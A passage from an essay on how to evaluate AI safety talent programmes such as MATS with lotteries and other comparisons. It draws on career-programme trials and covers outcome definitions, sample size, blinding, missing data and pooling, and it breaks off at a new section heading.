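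The funder thinks a place is equally likely to raise someone's chance of working in AI safety by 25 percentage points or by 5. At 25 points, the 120 extra places would bring in 30 people, worth $12 million at $400,000 each, for a net gain of $6 million. At 5 points, they would bring in 6 people, worth $2.4 million, for a net loss of $3.6 million. The average of the two results is a gain of $1.2 million, so without better evidence the funder should expand.

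Now suppose the programme runs the draw for 40 places, half of the losers enter the field, and the funder expands only if the measured effect is at least 12.5 points, where the benefit equals the cost. Despite the wide margin of error, the funder would avoid the bad expansion about 75% of the time and wrongly refuse the good one about 12% of the time. In millions of dollars, the expected benefit of having the result is

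$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 3.6 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.12 \times 6 \;\approx\; 1.0.$$

By comparison, the lottery would cost $120,000 and following people up perhaps $50,000. If there is a 50% chance that events will have made the decision irrelevant by then, the result is still worth about $500,000.

A lottery is worth less to a funder who is already confident. If the funder were 90% sure that the effect is 25 points, one noisy result would rarely change the decision and would be worth only about $70,000, less than the lottery costs. Kidd's position makes sense for someone that confident. The disagreement is therefore partly about how confident anyone should be when the existing evidence is mostly placement rates and participants' own estimates.

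If money is plentiful and mentors are scarce, as Kidd believes, the result would still help decide how mentors spend their time. If fellows near the admission cutoff gain little, a mentor might do more good by taking one fellow instead of two. The critic from global health also expected a trial to show how MATS helps people. It might show, for example, that lottery winners get jobs sooner but not better ones, or that fewer of them go into making AI more powerful. MATS could use either finding to change the programme, even if no funder changed a grant.

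## What randomised trials of career programmes have found

No AI safety programme in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a randomised trial, but organisers in animal advocacy, economics and technology have run them. Those trials give some idea of how large an effect to expect, and how soon.

### Two trials in animal advocacy

The closest precedent comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity founded in late 2019 to help people find work that improves the lives of animals. Like AI safety, animal advocacy is a small field that many people enter for moral reasons. In 2021 the charity published two trials, both with plans registered in advance. One tested a careers call of about an hour, and the other tested a nine-week online course on effective advocacy and career planning.

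Of the 134 people who applied for a call, the charity invited 68 at random, and 62 of them had one. Of the 321 who applied for the course, it invited 161. Only 120 of those completed at least a tenth of the course, and 42 finished it. The charity emailed the applicants it had not invited to apologise that it could not offer them the service. The analysis compared everyone invited with everyone turned away, except those for whom the charity lacked usable data.

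Six months after people applied, a survey measured their attitudes (such as which causes they thought most important), career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much they thought their expected impact had changed. People invited to a call scored 1.05 higher than the control group on career behaviour. That is roughly what we would see if one extra person in ten had taken a new role they thought would help animals, and similar numbers had joined a directory of advocates or discussed their plans in depth. Their ratings of their expected impact were 0.48 higher, equivalent to a quarter moving up one step on the answer scale.

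The course mainly affected career plans, where the difference was 0.67. About one extra person in five reported a small change to their long-term plans, and about one extra person in seven reported a small change to the job they would apply for next. These fractions are rough, because few of the differences on individual questions were statistically significant. Neither service changed attitudes.

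The charity had written down its predictions, so readers can see that the services did less than it expected. It later said that it had not thought carefully enough about what the scores would mean, and that the effects still seemed impressive, which may be fair.

### Why the two trials settled so little

Many people never answered the second survey, and a larger share dropped out of the control group than of the invited group. The economist David Reinstein, who advised the charity, called this differential attrition a substantial problem and doubted that anyone could be confident the services had an effect. He recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed on characteristics recorded before the trial, which suggests that dropout had undone some of the balance created by random assignment.

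Nobody knows which way this biased the results. The calls would appear more effective than they were if the rejected applicants who replied were mostly those still looking for help, and less effective if they were mostly the keenest advocates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. After additional analyses of its own, the charity was somewhat reassured that the services had caused the differences.

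The charity also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This check does not depend on who answers a survey or how much they want to please their adviser. The charity thought the results looked promising, but called the method subjective and said the follow-up was probably too short for most people to have acted on new plans. Reinstein recommended repeating the check later, with a rater who did not know which group each applicant had been in.

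The trials were also too small to detect a plausible effect on jobs. In its announcement of the course's 2022 cohort, Animal Advocacy Careers estimated that about 7% of earlier participants had started a new paid role in effective animal advocacy within six months. That would be about 11 of the 161 people invited. If half of them would have found such a role anyway, the two groups would differ by only five or six people, which could easily happen by chance.

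Participants liked the calls. In comments that Animal Advocacy Careers submitted to a charity evaluator in 2022, one called the advice motivating and another said the adviser had given them more confidence. Yet the calls had no detectable effect on attitudes six months later. This did not worry the charity, since people who apply for such a call may already have the right attitudes and lack only a plan. But the charity could not have predicted from praise given straight after a call which of the four measures would change.

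### What organisers did next

The charity estimated from the trials that calls open to any applicant were about half as cost-effective as the course. A call took staff about two hours per person, while an extra course participant cost almost nothing. Reinstein thought the evidence did not justify this comparison, because different kinds of people had applied for the two services and nobody had assigned applicants to one or the other.

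By 2023 the charity was relying mainly on interviews. Staff asked people who had found jobs how much its services had contributed, then scored each placement for importance and for how likely it was to have happened anyway. Adjusted for these scores, calls cost $3,056 per placement and the course $6,335, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers*. This reversed the earlier ranking, possibly because the charity had started aiming its calls at especially promising people. But the interviews also rely on people's own accounts of what would have happened without the charity, and people may give more credit to an adviser they have spoken to than to a website.

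Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers who want to do good with their careers, had a similar experience without randomising. In 2023 it compared students accepted for its residential Changemakers Fellowship with narrowly rejected applicants after three months, adjusting for differences between them. The effects were smaller than it had hoped for the money spent, and it put its residential programmes on hold indefinitely. It then expanded its online fellowships, partly because most participants said they had changed their career plans. This was a weaker test than the one it had used for the residential programme, since 71% of rejected applicants at Future Academy also said they had changed their plans.

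### Trials that measured jobs

Larger trials elsewhere have followed people's actual careers. Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, tested two programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women enter the technology sector. In Mentoring, a senior woman in the industry met her mentee weekly for four months. In Challenges, which cost about $15 a person, participants completed six online assignments that built up to a finished piece of work to show employers, such as a mobile app design.

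CeMENT is a two-day workshop for women in junior academic posts in economics, held alongside the American Economic Association's annual meeting. Participants discuss their research in small groups with senior economists and attend panels on publishing, grants and promotion. Between 2004 and 2014, the organisers grouped suitable applicants by research area and chose participants by lottery within each area. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, traced the careers of 365 of these applicants up to autumn 2018.

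| Programme | People analysed | Follow-up | Outcome | Effect, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 298 | 12 months | Technology job (46% of controls) | +15 (4 to 26) |
| Challenges | 384 | 12 months | Technology job (27% of controls) | +11 (2 to 21) |
| CeMENT | 365 | 4 to 14 years | Tenured or tenure-track post (74% of both groups together) | +11 (0 to 22) |

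In the Polish trial, part of Mentoring's effect was to change which jobs people took. It raised the share with any new job by only 8 percentage points, which could be chance, and lowered the share who took a job outside technology by 8 points. About half of the extra technology workers would probably have found other work without it. Moving them into technology still counts as success for a programme that exists to move people into a field.

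Research assistants who did not know who had won a place classified the jobs from LinkedIn profiles, as Reinstein had recommended to the animal charity. They found everyone in the Mentoring trial but lacked data on 17 of 183 participants and 7 of 225 controls in the Challenges trial. Athey and Palikot report that the Challenges effect remained statistically significant under extreme assumptions about the missing people. The harshest assumption is that every missing control and no missing participant had a technology job. The published counts then give an effect of about 5.5 points, which could be due to chance. That assumption is unlikely, but the result for Challenges is less secure than that for Mentoring.

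People also found jobs between the draw and the start of each programme. Another 17 women who had won places on Challenges dropped out for this reason, and the main analysis excludes them. Athey and Palikot found that including them did not overturn the result. ARENA would face the same problem with participants who already have jobs lined up. An evaluator should keep such people in the group they were drawn into, because nobody can identify their counterparts in the control group.

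Beyond the 11-point gain, CeMENT's results were mixed. The workshop had no clear effect on the overall share of women with tenure; the estimate was a 5-point reduction, with a wide margin of error. But it raised the share with tenure at a top-50 economics department worldwide by 9 points and reduced the share with tenure at an unranked one by 12. It seems to have helped women stay in academia and reach higher-ranked departments. Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before the tenure decision than the control group did; the average for everyone in the study was 7.3.

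These are large effects for a two-day workshop. Ginther and colleagues point out that participants often stayed in touch for years, so the workshop may have worked by starting lasting relationships. But they report effects on many outcomes and registered the trial only after it had started, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

A randomised trial has also found benefits from a coding bootcamp, though with less detail on their size. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak studied an intensive part-time course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá, in which randomly selected applicants won places with a scholarship for most of the fees. Soon after the course ended, the winners had better coding skills and were more likely to have found a technology job. The registry entry, *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, describes a second randomisation within the trial,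 in which some students were encouraged to team up with another woman in the class. A talent programme could similarly randomise one of its own components, such as a weekly call with an alumnus, to test its effect.

These trials are more encouraging than the wider evidence on job training. Athey and Palikot cite a review by David Card and colleagues of over 200 studies, which found that traditional training for unemployed people had almost no effect on employment at first and modest benefits after two or three years. AI safety fellows have more in common with Polish career changers than with the long-term unemployed, but a funder who looked only at the successful trials would still expect too much.

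### When the effects appeared

Participants in Mentoring began finding technology jobs during the programme, probably because mentors introduced them to employers. The gains from Challenges came mostly after it ended, once participants had completed work they could show employers. Both programmes showed a gap between participants and the control group within about a year of applying. This supports the argument that a programme meant to speed people into jobs should show early results.

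An earlier analysis of the CeMENT mentoring workshops, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010), found that gains in research output took years to appear. It covered 126 participants and 91 controls from the first three workshops. There was little sign of any benefit after one year, but after five years, participants in the first workshop had about three more publications than their controls and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal.

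Participants rated the workshop 6.63 out of 7 on average as they left, before anyone could have measured its effect on their careers. An evaluator who stopped after a year would have found almost no measurable benefit despite the excellent ratings, and might have concluded that participants enjoyed the workshop but gained little from it.

In a small draw, chance can leave the groups unbalanced, as it did in the second workshop, where every applicant from a top-ten department won a place. Those participants had more publications before the workshop, so their later success exaggerated its effect. When Blau and colleagues adjusted for applicants' earlier record, the three-year gain in the share with a top publication fell from 20 percentage points to 9. The first workshop had no such imbalance, and its five-year gain fell only from 25 points to 20.

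Some short programmes may change only people's plans at first. Asri, Asri and Hoeffler tested ten hours of career exploration with over 6,000 students in urban India, randomising by school. The programme led students to plan better for the future and give more weight to their own interests. Such changes, like the changes in plans that the animal charity measured, could lead to different careers, but an evaluator would have to keep following people to find out.

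### How much of the gap was selection

The Mentoring trial also allows a rare direct measurement of selection bias. Each mentor named two preferred candidates, and a random draw decided which one she would mentor. Athey and Palikot followed both candidates, as well as 468 eligible applicants whom no mentor had chosen.

A little over a year after applying, 52% of the mentees had technology jobs, compared with 43% of the candidates who lost the draw and 19% of the applicants no mentor chose. Someone who compared the mentees only with the applicants no mentor chose would have found a gap of 33 points, but the programme's effect was only 9 points. The other 24 points arose because mentors had picked people with better prospects.

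Those figures leave out people whose profiles gave only the year they started a job. The main estimate includes them, which is why its effect is 15 points. Including them also raises the rate for rejected applicants, probably to around 30%, since rejected applicants and latecomers to Challenges together averaged 28%. The gap would then be about 31 points, split almost evenly between the effect and selection bias. Selection accounts for at least half of the gap whether or not these people are included. MATS is more selective than Dare IT, whose mentors had about four eligible applicants each, so a similar comparison at MATS could contain even more selection bias.

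### Who gained most

Mothers gained far more from Mentoring than other women did. Among mothers, 59% of those who took part found technology jobs, compared with 24% of those who did not. Among women without children, the figures were about 60% and 53%. Participants in both groups found jobs at almost the same rate, but the programme's estimated effect was 35 percentage points for mothers and 7 for other women. The estimate for mothers comes from fewer than 80 people and could be off by 19 points either way, but the difference between the groups is probably real.

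The mentoring results bear on the dispute about whether programmes do most for their strongest applicants. Mentors without managerial experience tended to choose women who were already likely to succeed. Of their candidates who lost the draw, 55% found technology jobs anyway, and the mentoring had no measurable effect. Managers chose women with weaker prospects, 38% of whom found such jobs without help, and their mentoring raised that share by 26 percentage points. Managers may also have been better mentors, with more useful contacts, so the choice of mentee may not explain the whole difference. These results measure whether women found technology jobs, not whether a brilliant mentee went on to do better work because of her mentor.

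Which programme worked best also depended on experience. Challenges raised technology employment by 28 percentage points among women with less than five years of work experience and had no effect on the rest. Mentoring had the opposite pattern. An AI safety funder choosing between a fellowship and a cheap course might likewise find that each suits different people, which the average effect of each programme would not show.

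### How far this carries over to AI safety

The trials reduce several doubts about whether randomisation is practical. Of the 160 Polish mentors, 151 agreed to name two candidates and accept whichever one was chosen at random. The other nine did not want to spend time choosing someone they might not get to mentor. Kidd worries that MATS would lose its mentors' goodwill by randomising. Like MATS mentors, the Polish mentors were unpaid volunteers. However, MATS fellows work on research that matters to their mentors, so a MATS mentor loses more by getting their second choice.

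CeMENT shows that organisers can cope with reapplication and long follow-up. Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Ginther and colleagues used the original draw to estimate the effect of attending, so these later attendances did not invalidate the comparison. They located all but seven of the 365 women because universities list their staff publicly. AI safety researchers are nearly as easy to find, though people who leave the field may not be.

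The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI safety programmes. Poland's technology sector employed 250,000 people in 2021 and wages were rising by about 9% a year, so there were jobs for women who became better candidates. An AI safety fellow may improve just as much and find no vacancy. Most CeMENT participants already had academic posts, so that trial is better evidence on whether a fellowship helps researchers stay in the field than on whether it brings people in. However, a full-time fellowship such as MATS could plausibly do more than a weekly call or a two-day workshop.

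If a fellowship with an 80% placement rate had the same effect as Mentoring, 65% of its fellows would have entered AI safety without it. In the earlier example of a funder considering 40 more places a year, the expansion broke even at an effect of 12.5 percentage points, which is between the estimates for Mentoring and Challenges. These trials therefore give that funder no clear reason to expand or to refuse. The estimates are also imprecise, because each trial had about 300 to 400 people, and each trial's results are compatible with an effect of either 5 or 20 points.

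## Outcomes, sample sizes and missing data

The trials in Poland and in American economics left wide uncertainty about the size of their effects, and most AI safety cohorts are much smaller. Before collecting any data, an evaluator therefore needs to decide what counts as success and then work out whether the study could answer the question.

### What counts as an AI safety job

Thomas-Walters proposes full-time AI safety work eighteen months after the admission decision as the main outcome. Measuring from the decision gives admitted and rejected applicants the same starting point. By eighteen months, the programme has also stopped paying most fellows. A MATS fellow who takes a twelve-month extension spends about fifteen months on the programme, so a check after one year would count that fellow as working in AI safety while still on the programme. The definition should exclude work that the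 programme funds. It should also state whether independent research on a short grant counts, as it did in MATS's 2024 placement rate.

Jobs at the companies that build the most advanced AI are more contentious. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows (4.5%) worked at these companies outside the safety teams. Jobs making AI more capable would hardly count as a success for a safety fellowship, and some people doubt the value of the safety jobs too. One view in *Survey of AI safety* is that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the companies, and that this is fine but not enough. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argues that junior safety staff at OpenAI can change almost nothing there and help the company look responsible.

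The choice can change the result a great deal, as in this hypothetical comparison:

| Job after eighteen months | 100 admitted | 100 in comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside the frontier companies | 42 | 38 |
| Safety team at a frontier company | 20 | 12 |
| Other job at a frontier company | 8 | 3 |
| Anything else | 30 | 47 |

The programme adds 12 points if safety-team jobs at frontier companies count, 4 if they don't, and 17 if any job at those companies counts. Someone who thinks each job outside the safety teams cancels out one safety job would put the gain at 7. An evaluator can publish all four figures and let readers apply their own view, but should name the main outcome in advance, because it will be tempting to choose the largest figure once the results are in.

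### Time to a first role

For a programme that aims mainly at acceleration, as MATS does, the natural measure is the time from the admission decision to a person's first role. Suppose nobody in either group works in the field at the start, and these shares have begun a first role by each date:

| Months since the decision | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 40% | 60% | 70% | 74% | 76% |
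| Comparison group | 15% | 35% | 55% | 66% | 75% |

After three years the groups are almost level, and an evaluator who looked only then would find next to no effect. But half of the admitted applicants had started a role by about month 9, compared with month 16 or 17 for the others. The average gain is the area between the two curves. If $F_1(t)$ and $F_0(t)$ are the shares of admitted applicants and of the comparison group who have started a role by month $t$,

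$$\text{average months gained} = \int_0^{36} \left[F_1(t) - F_0(t)\right] dt \approx 4.7.$$

For 100 admitted applicants who stay in the field once they enter it, that is about 39 extra years of work.

Evaluators will lose track of some people before the three years are up. Suppose that 100 rejected applicants are looking for a role. In the first six months 20 find one, and the evaluator then loses contact with another 20. Of the remaining 60, 15 find a role in the next six months. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for such data, takes the share of tracked people still looking at the end of each period and multiplies these shares together. This gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so an estimated 40% found a role within a year. Counting the lost people as still looking would give 35%, and leaving them out would give 44%. The method assumes that the lost people had the same chances of finding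 a role as those the evaluator could still follow.

Both groups must also be looking for work at the same time. Kairos, which runs the research programme SPAR and supports university groups, used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months and attributes the drop mainly to a stronger sense of urgency about moving into the field (Kairos, 2026). An evaluator who compared this year's participants with those from 2024 would mistake that wider change for an effect of the programme.

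Publications also need to be counted over a fixed period. In MATS's 2025 survey, all 10 respondents whose latest cohort was 5.0 or 5.1 reported a publication since the programme, compared with 12 of the 33 from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1, who had less time to publish. The evaluator should also decide whether to count papers from the fellowship project, since rejected applicants had no such project. Counting only papers from later projects would show whether fellows keep publishing after the programme's support ends.

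### Coding careers without knowing who got in

Someone has to decide from public records whether each person works in AI safety, and job titles can be ambiguous. A research engineer at Anthropic might work on safety or on making models more capable. Universities have similar trouble classifying the careers of people with doctorates. In *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (Stayart, Brandt and colleagues, 2020), six coders classified 572 alumni from their job titles, employers and online profiles. The coders disagreed over several categories, so the team rewrote its guidance and tried again with eight coders and 219 alumni. The coders still disagreed about academic posts, though all of them worked in career development for scientists. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* notes that few such schemes have been tested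 for reliability.

Stayart and colleagues wanted a score of at least 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Suppose two coders each classify 80% of people as working in AI safety, and they disagree on 10% of cases. They would disagree on about 32% by chance alone, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.32, or 0.69, which is just short of the threshold.

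Coders should also be blind, meaning that they do not know whom the programme admitted. Profiles often mention the fellowship, so an assistant should first copy out only the job titles, employers, duties and dates. The evidence on blinding comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) found that, in comparisons within the same trials, assessors who knew who had received the treatment exaggerated its benefits (ratio of odds ratios 0.86). If a programme had no effect and half of each group entered AI safety, a bias of that size would make the share of participants who did so appear to be 54%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no bias across all outcomes combined, but a ratio of 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes that require judgement, which would turn 50% into 61%.

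Deciding whether a job is in AI safety is a yes-or-no judgement of this sort. The 0.64 comes from a single study with a wide margin of error, and Pitre and colleagues found only one adjusted estimate, which showed no exaggeration. Still, blinding the coders takes a programme very little effort.

Evaluators also have to search equally hard for both groups. Kairos used an AI agent to find past participants in full-time AI safety roles, and staff then checked everyone it had identified, which left about 80 people. This check removes people the agent wrongly counted but does not recover those it missed. In a comparison, staff should also check a sample of the people the agent marked as outside the field.

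### Registering the plan

Evaluators should put all these choices in a dated public document before they see any outcomes, a practice called preregistration. If a programme has no effect and an evaluator tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The document should state the main outcome and when it will be measured, the rule for choosing near-miss applicants, how to handle people nobody can trace, and the exact analysis.

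Preregistration offers less protection when a study looks back at past cohorts. One of Kidd's critics pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and hand over its data only if it liked the result. The programme could rule this out by agreeing, before anyone looks up the rejected applicants, to give an outside team its data on every cohort from certain years and to have the team publish whatever it finds.

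### How many people a study needs

Let $p_0$ be the share of the comparison group expected to enter the field, $p_1$ the share of participants, and $\delta$ the difference between them. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size $\delta$ (80% power). When about half of each group enters the field, each $p(1-p)$ is close to its maximum of 0.25, and the formula becomes roughly $n = 3.92/\delta^2$.

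| People in each group | Smallest effect the study can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points |
| 120 | 18 points |
| 240 | 13 points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

Detecting an effect of 15 points, as large as that of the Polish Mentoring programme, would take about 175 people in each group. Unequal groups give less precision than equal groups with the same total number of people. MATS's roughly 120 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants in summer 2026 give about the same precision as two groups of 83, enough to detect an effect of about 22 points.

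Adjusting for application records can reduce the required sample sizes a little. If the records explain a fraction $R^2$ of the variation in outcomes, an evaluator needs $n(1-R^2)$ people instead of $n$. By MATS's overall figure, applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. If they also explained a quarter of the variation in career outcomes, the required sample would fall from 390 to about 290.

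A cutoff comparison needs several times as many people as a lottery because admission and scores rise together. The evaluator has to estimate how outcomes change with the score on each side of the cutoff, then extend both lines to the cutoff, so a small error in either slope changes the estimated effect. In Owen and Varian's basic model, a cutoff comparison needs four times as many applicants, or about 3,100 instead of 780 to detect an effect of 10 percentage points. If crossing the cutoff raises attendance by only 60 points, a 10-point effect of attending produces a 6-point jump at the cutoff, and the study needs about 8,700 applicants.

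### Reading a result that is not significant

If a programme raises the share of fellows who enter the field by 10 percentage points, a study comparing 60 fellows with 60 equally promising near-miss applicants has only a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant effect. If 33 fellows and 30 of the other applicants enter the field, the estimated effect is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +23. An evaluator could not conclude from this that the programme doesn't work, because the interval includes effects larger than any in the Polish trials' main results.

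A statistically significant result from such a small study would overstate the true effect by at least three-quarters, because only an estimate of about 18 points or more would count as significant.

To show that a programme makes no practical difference, an evaluator has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. Ruling out an effect larger than 5 percentage points in either direction requires about 1,700 people in each group, even if the true effect is zero.

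Bayesian analysis can make a small study more useful by combining its result with what people believed beforehand. Suppose a funder who has read the Polish trials expects an effect of about 10 points and is two-thirds sure that it lies between 0 and 20. After the 5-point result, the funder's best estimate falls to about 7. The probability that the effect exceeds 12.5 points, the break-even figure in the earlier example of 40 extra places, falls from 40% to 22%. That could change the funder's decision, even though the result was not statistically significant.

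A sceptic who expected no effect, and was two-thirds sure that it lay within 5 points of zero, would revise their estimate to only about 1 point. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, so evaluators should register them with the rest of the plan and report results for more than one set of beliefs.

### Rare, very large successes

These calculations treat every fellow's job as equally valuable. Suppose instead that 59 of a programme's 60 fellows produce one unit of value each and the other produces 59, half of the cohort's total. Without the programme, only one person in 120 would have produced 59 units, and everyone else would still have produced one. The programme then raises the average value per person from about 1.5 to 2, a gain of about a third. If the exceptional people would all have entered the field anyway, an evaluator who counted jobs would find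 no effect, because the placement rate would be the same with or without the programme.

Even if a study measured value directly, 60 people in each group would be too few to detect the doubling reliably. The fellows would include more exceptional people than the comparison group only 47% of the time. The groups would tie 35% of the time, and the comparison group would be ahead 18% of the time. Reliable detection would take about 2,800 people in each group, and MATS would need 23 cohorts to supply that many fellows.

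A study would need fewer people if it measured an intermediate outcome that is more common than exceptional success and tends to come before it. For example, evaluators could pay both groups to complete a research task and have experts mark it blind. If 25% of fellows and 15% of near-miss applicants scored above a high bar, about 250 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Evaluators could also count people who win funding for their own research agenda or who supervise other researchers within three years. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others was holding organisations back.

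The same interviews led MATS to recommend standardised mentor evaluations. These could help compare fellows across programmes, but mentors do not evaluate the people they reject. In MATS's existing evaluations, the four scores also mostly reflect one overall impression. Any intermediate outcome needs checking against later careers, because a programme could coach its fellows to do well on a research task without making an exceptional success more likely.

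Kairos also assumes that a few people account for most of the value, and it pays particular attention to the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR. An evaluator could focus on a similar group but would have to choose it using application records. If staff choose promising people after working with them for months, nobody can find their counterparts among the rejected applicants.

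Another approach is to ask successful people what influenced them. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving describes one such survey in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2023, her team asked 329 people who were doing important work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 2% named MATS, which was still new. A survey like this can reach exceptional people whom a small cohort study would miss. But it relies on their own accounts of what mattered, and it leaves out people who had the same influences and did something else.

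In a case-control study, an evaluator would identify the leading researchers among several programmes' past applicants, both admitted and rejected, find other applicants with similar scores, and compare how many in each group the programmes had admitted. Selection bias would remain a concern because selectors may have noticed promise that the scores didn't reflect.

### People whose outcomes are missing

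Programmes usually find it easier to keep in touch with alumni than with people they rejected. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a similar pattern in medicine, where people who know they are in the control group drop out more often than those who know they are getting the treatment. The animal advocacy trials had the same problem.

Such differential attrition can make a programme appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that 60% of both groups work in AI safety, but the evaluator finds 95% of the fellows and 80% of the rejected applicants, and counts anyone not found as outside the field. The measured rates would be 57% for fellows and 48% for rejected applicants, a gap of 9 points. MATS's analysis of its 2025 survey similarly counted blank answers as "no". This is cautious when describing alumni alone, but it can exaggerate the programme's effect when comparing them with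 people who are harder to reach.

David Reinstein, commenting on the Animal Advocacy Careers trials, recommended a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. Suppose a lottery offers places to 100 people and turns away another 100. Of those offered a place, 90 answer the survey, and 63 of them (70%) work in AI safety. Of those turned away, 72 answer, and 36 of them (50%) work in AI safety, so the raw gap is 20 percentage points.

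Lee's method assumes that an offer never makes anyone less likely to answer. On that assumption, about 18 of the 90 answered only because they got an offer, and they have no counterparts among the 72. Nobody knows which 18 they are, so the evaluator removes them in the two most extreme ways. First, all 18 work in AI safety, and then none of them do:

$$\frac{63-18}{72} - \frac{36}{72} = 12.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{63}{72} - \frac{36}{72} = 37.5 \text{ points}.$$

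The effect of the offer on people who would answer whether or not they received it lies between these Lee bounds, before allowing for chance. Without the assumption, the evaluator would have to fill in every missing answer first in the least favourable way and then in the most favourable way, which gives a range from −1 to +37 for the whole group.

The Lee bounds narrow quickly as response rates become more equal. If 84 of those turned away had answered and half of them worked in the field, the range would be 18 to 25 points. Reinstein warned that the bounds tend to be very wide when many people's outcomes are missing. He suggested paying people enough that nearly everyone answers, or limiting a study to people with LinkedIn accounts. The accounts would need to predate the admission decision, since a fellowship could prompt someone to open one.

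### Pooling programmes

Few programmes have 390 fellows and 390 near-miss applicants to compare, but ten programmes with 40 of each could pool their data and have 400 of each. They would have to use the same outcome, follow-up date and coding guide. Evaluators should still compare people within each programme, since a score of 7 at one may reflect different qualities from a 7 at another. They also need to identify people who appear in more than one programme's records, because one programme's near-miss applicant may be another's fellow.

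Simply merging the data would assume that every programme has the same effect. Evaluators can instead use a partial-pooling model, which lets the effects differ around an average. Let $y_j$ be the estimate for programme $j$, $s_j$ its standard error and $\theta_j$ its true effect:

$$y_j \sim N(\theta_j, s_j^2), \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

The average effect is $\mu$, and $\tau$ measures how much the programmes truly differ. The best estimate for one programme is then a weighted average of its own result and the overall one:

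$$\hat{\theta}_j = w_j y_j + (1 - w_j)\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}.$$

With 40 people in each group, a programme's own estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. Suppose the true effects average 12 points across programmes, with a standard deviation ($\tau$) of 6. A programme that measured an effect of 30 points would then have a pooled estimate of 16. With 160 people in each group, its pooled estimate would be 22, which is closer to its own result. The average across the ten small programmes would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

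This stops funders from rewarding a small programme for a lucky cohort, but it also understates the results of a small programme that really is exceptional. The average could be misleading if it mixed weekend workshops with paid research fellowships, so evaluators should pool similar programmes. Even then, ten programmes give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, on which the individual results depend.

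### Permission to use applicants' records

Thomas-Walters says that before reusing past applicants' records, a programme should either ask for fresh consent or write a legitimate-interests assessment, a documented case that the need for the data outweighs the intrusion. Asking for consent can itself produce missing data. If 80% of alumni agree but only 30% of rejected applicants do, the evaluator will again have very wide bounds. For future rounds, Thomas-Walters recommends a checkbox on the application form.

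Dividing the work among three people would protect applicants' privacy and keep the coders blind. One person would use names to look up careers but never see scores or admission decisions. A second would replace the names with codes, and an analyst would receive the coded careers together with the scores and decisions. Stayart and colleagues got approval from ethics boards at the three universities that supplied their records, on condition that they removed identifying details. Data-sharing limits still prevented them from reporting their preliminary coding of 2,587 alumni. The AI safety field is small enough that colleagues could recognise someone from a cohort and a job title, so evaluators should publish only group results.

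Kairos is building some of the infrastructure for a pooled study. Its Talent Commons, which it is piloting with several organisations in the United States, is a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. Kairos describes it as "consent-first", and people will be able to see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. In a job advertisement, *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos names MATS, GovAI and Horizon as the kind of programmes that could use the database to share leads. It also hopes the database could later support a system for tracking programmes' impact.

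The database's main purpose is recruitment, which complicates its use for evaluation. Kairos would need separate permission to use profiles for research, because agreeing to let employers see a profile doesn't cover that use. People who leave the field have the least reason to stay in the database. If the database helps near-miss applicants find jobs, the field will be better off, but the gap between them and fellows will shrink. An evaluator would need a fixed copy of each programme's scores and decisions from before anyone used the database to hire.

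Programmes also need a reason to adopt the same definitions, and a large funder could give them one. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) mentions a possible project on clearer standards, which the funder had already raised, as Open Philanthropy, after a call for organisations that promote effective giving. The team behind the 2026 statement funds career programmes across many causes, and is already paying for a study of the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries. Bergal's separate team funds MATS, BlueDot and other AI safety programmes. It gave away over $150 million in 2025, and could make saved application scores and a research-consent checkbox conditions of its next grants.

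## Whether the field gains when a participant gets a job

A pooled study with hundreds of applicants could show that programmes get more people into AI safety jobs. But even with perfect randomisation, a funder could be unsure whether the field had grown, because a fellow may have taken a job that someone else would have got. In her audit of 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters set two conditions for growth: the participant would not otherwise have got the role, and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it. She found that none of the programmes had published anything on the second condition.

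### How a lottery can count one job twice

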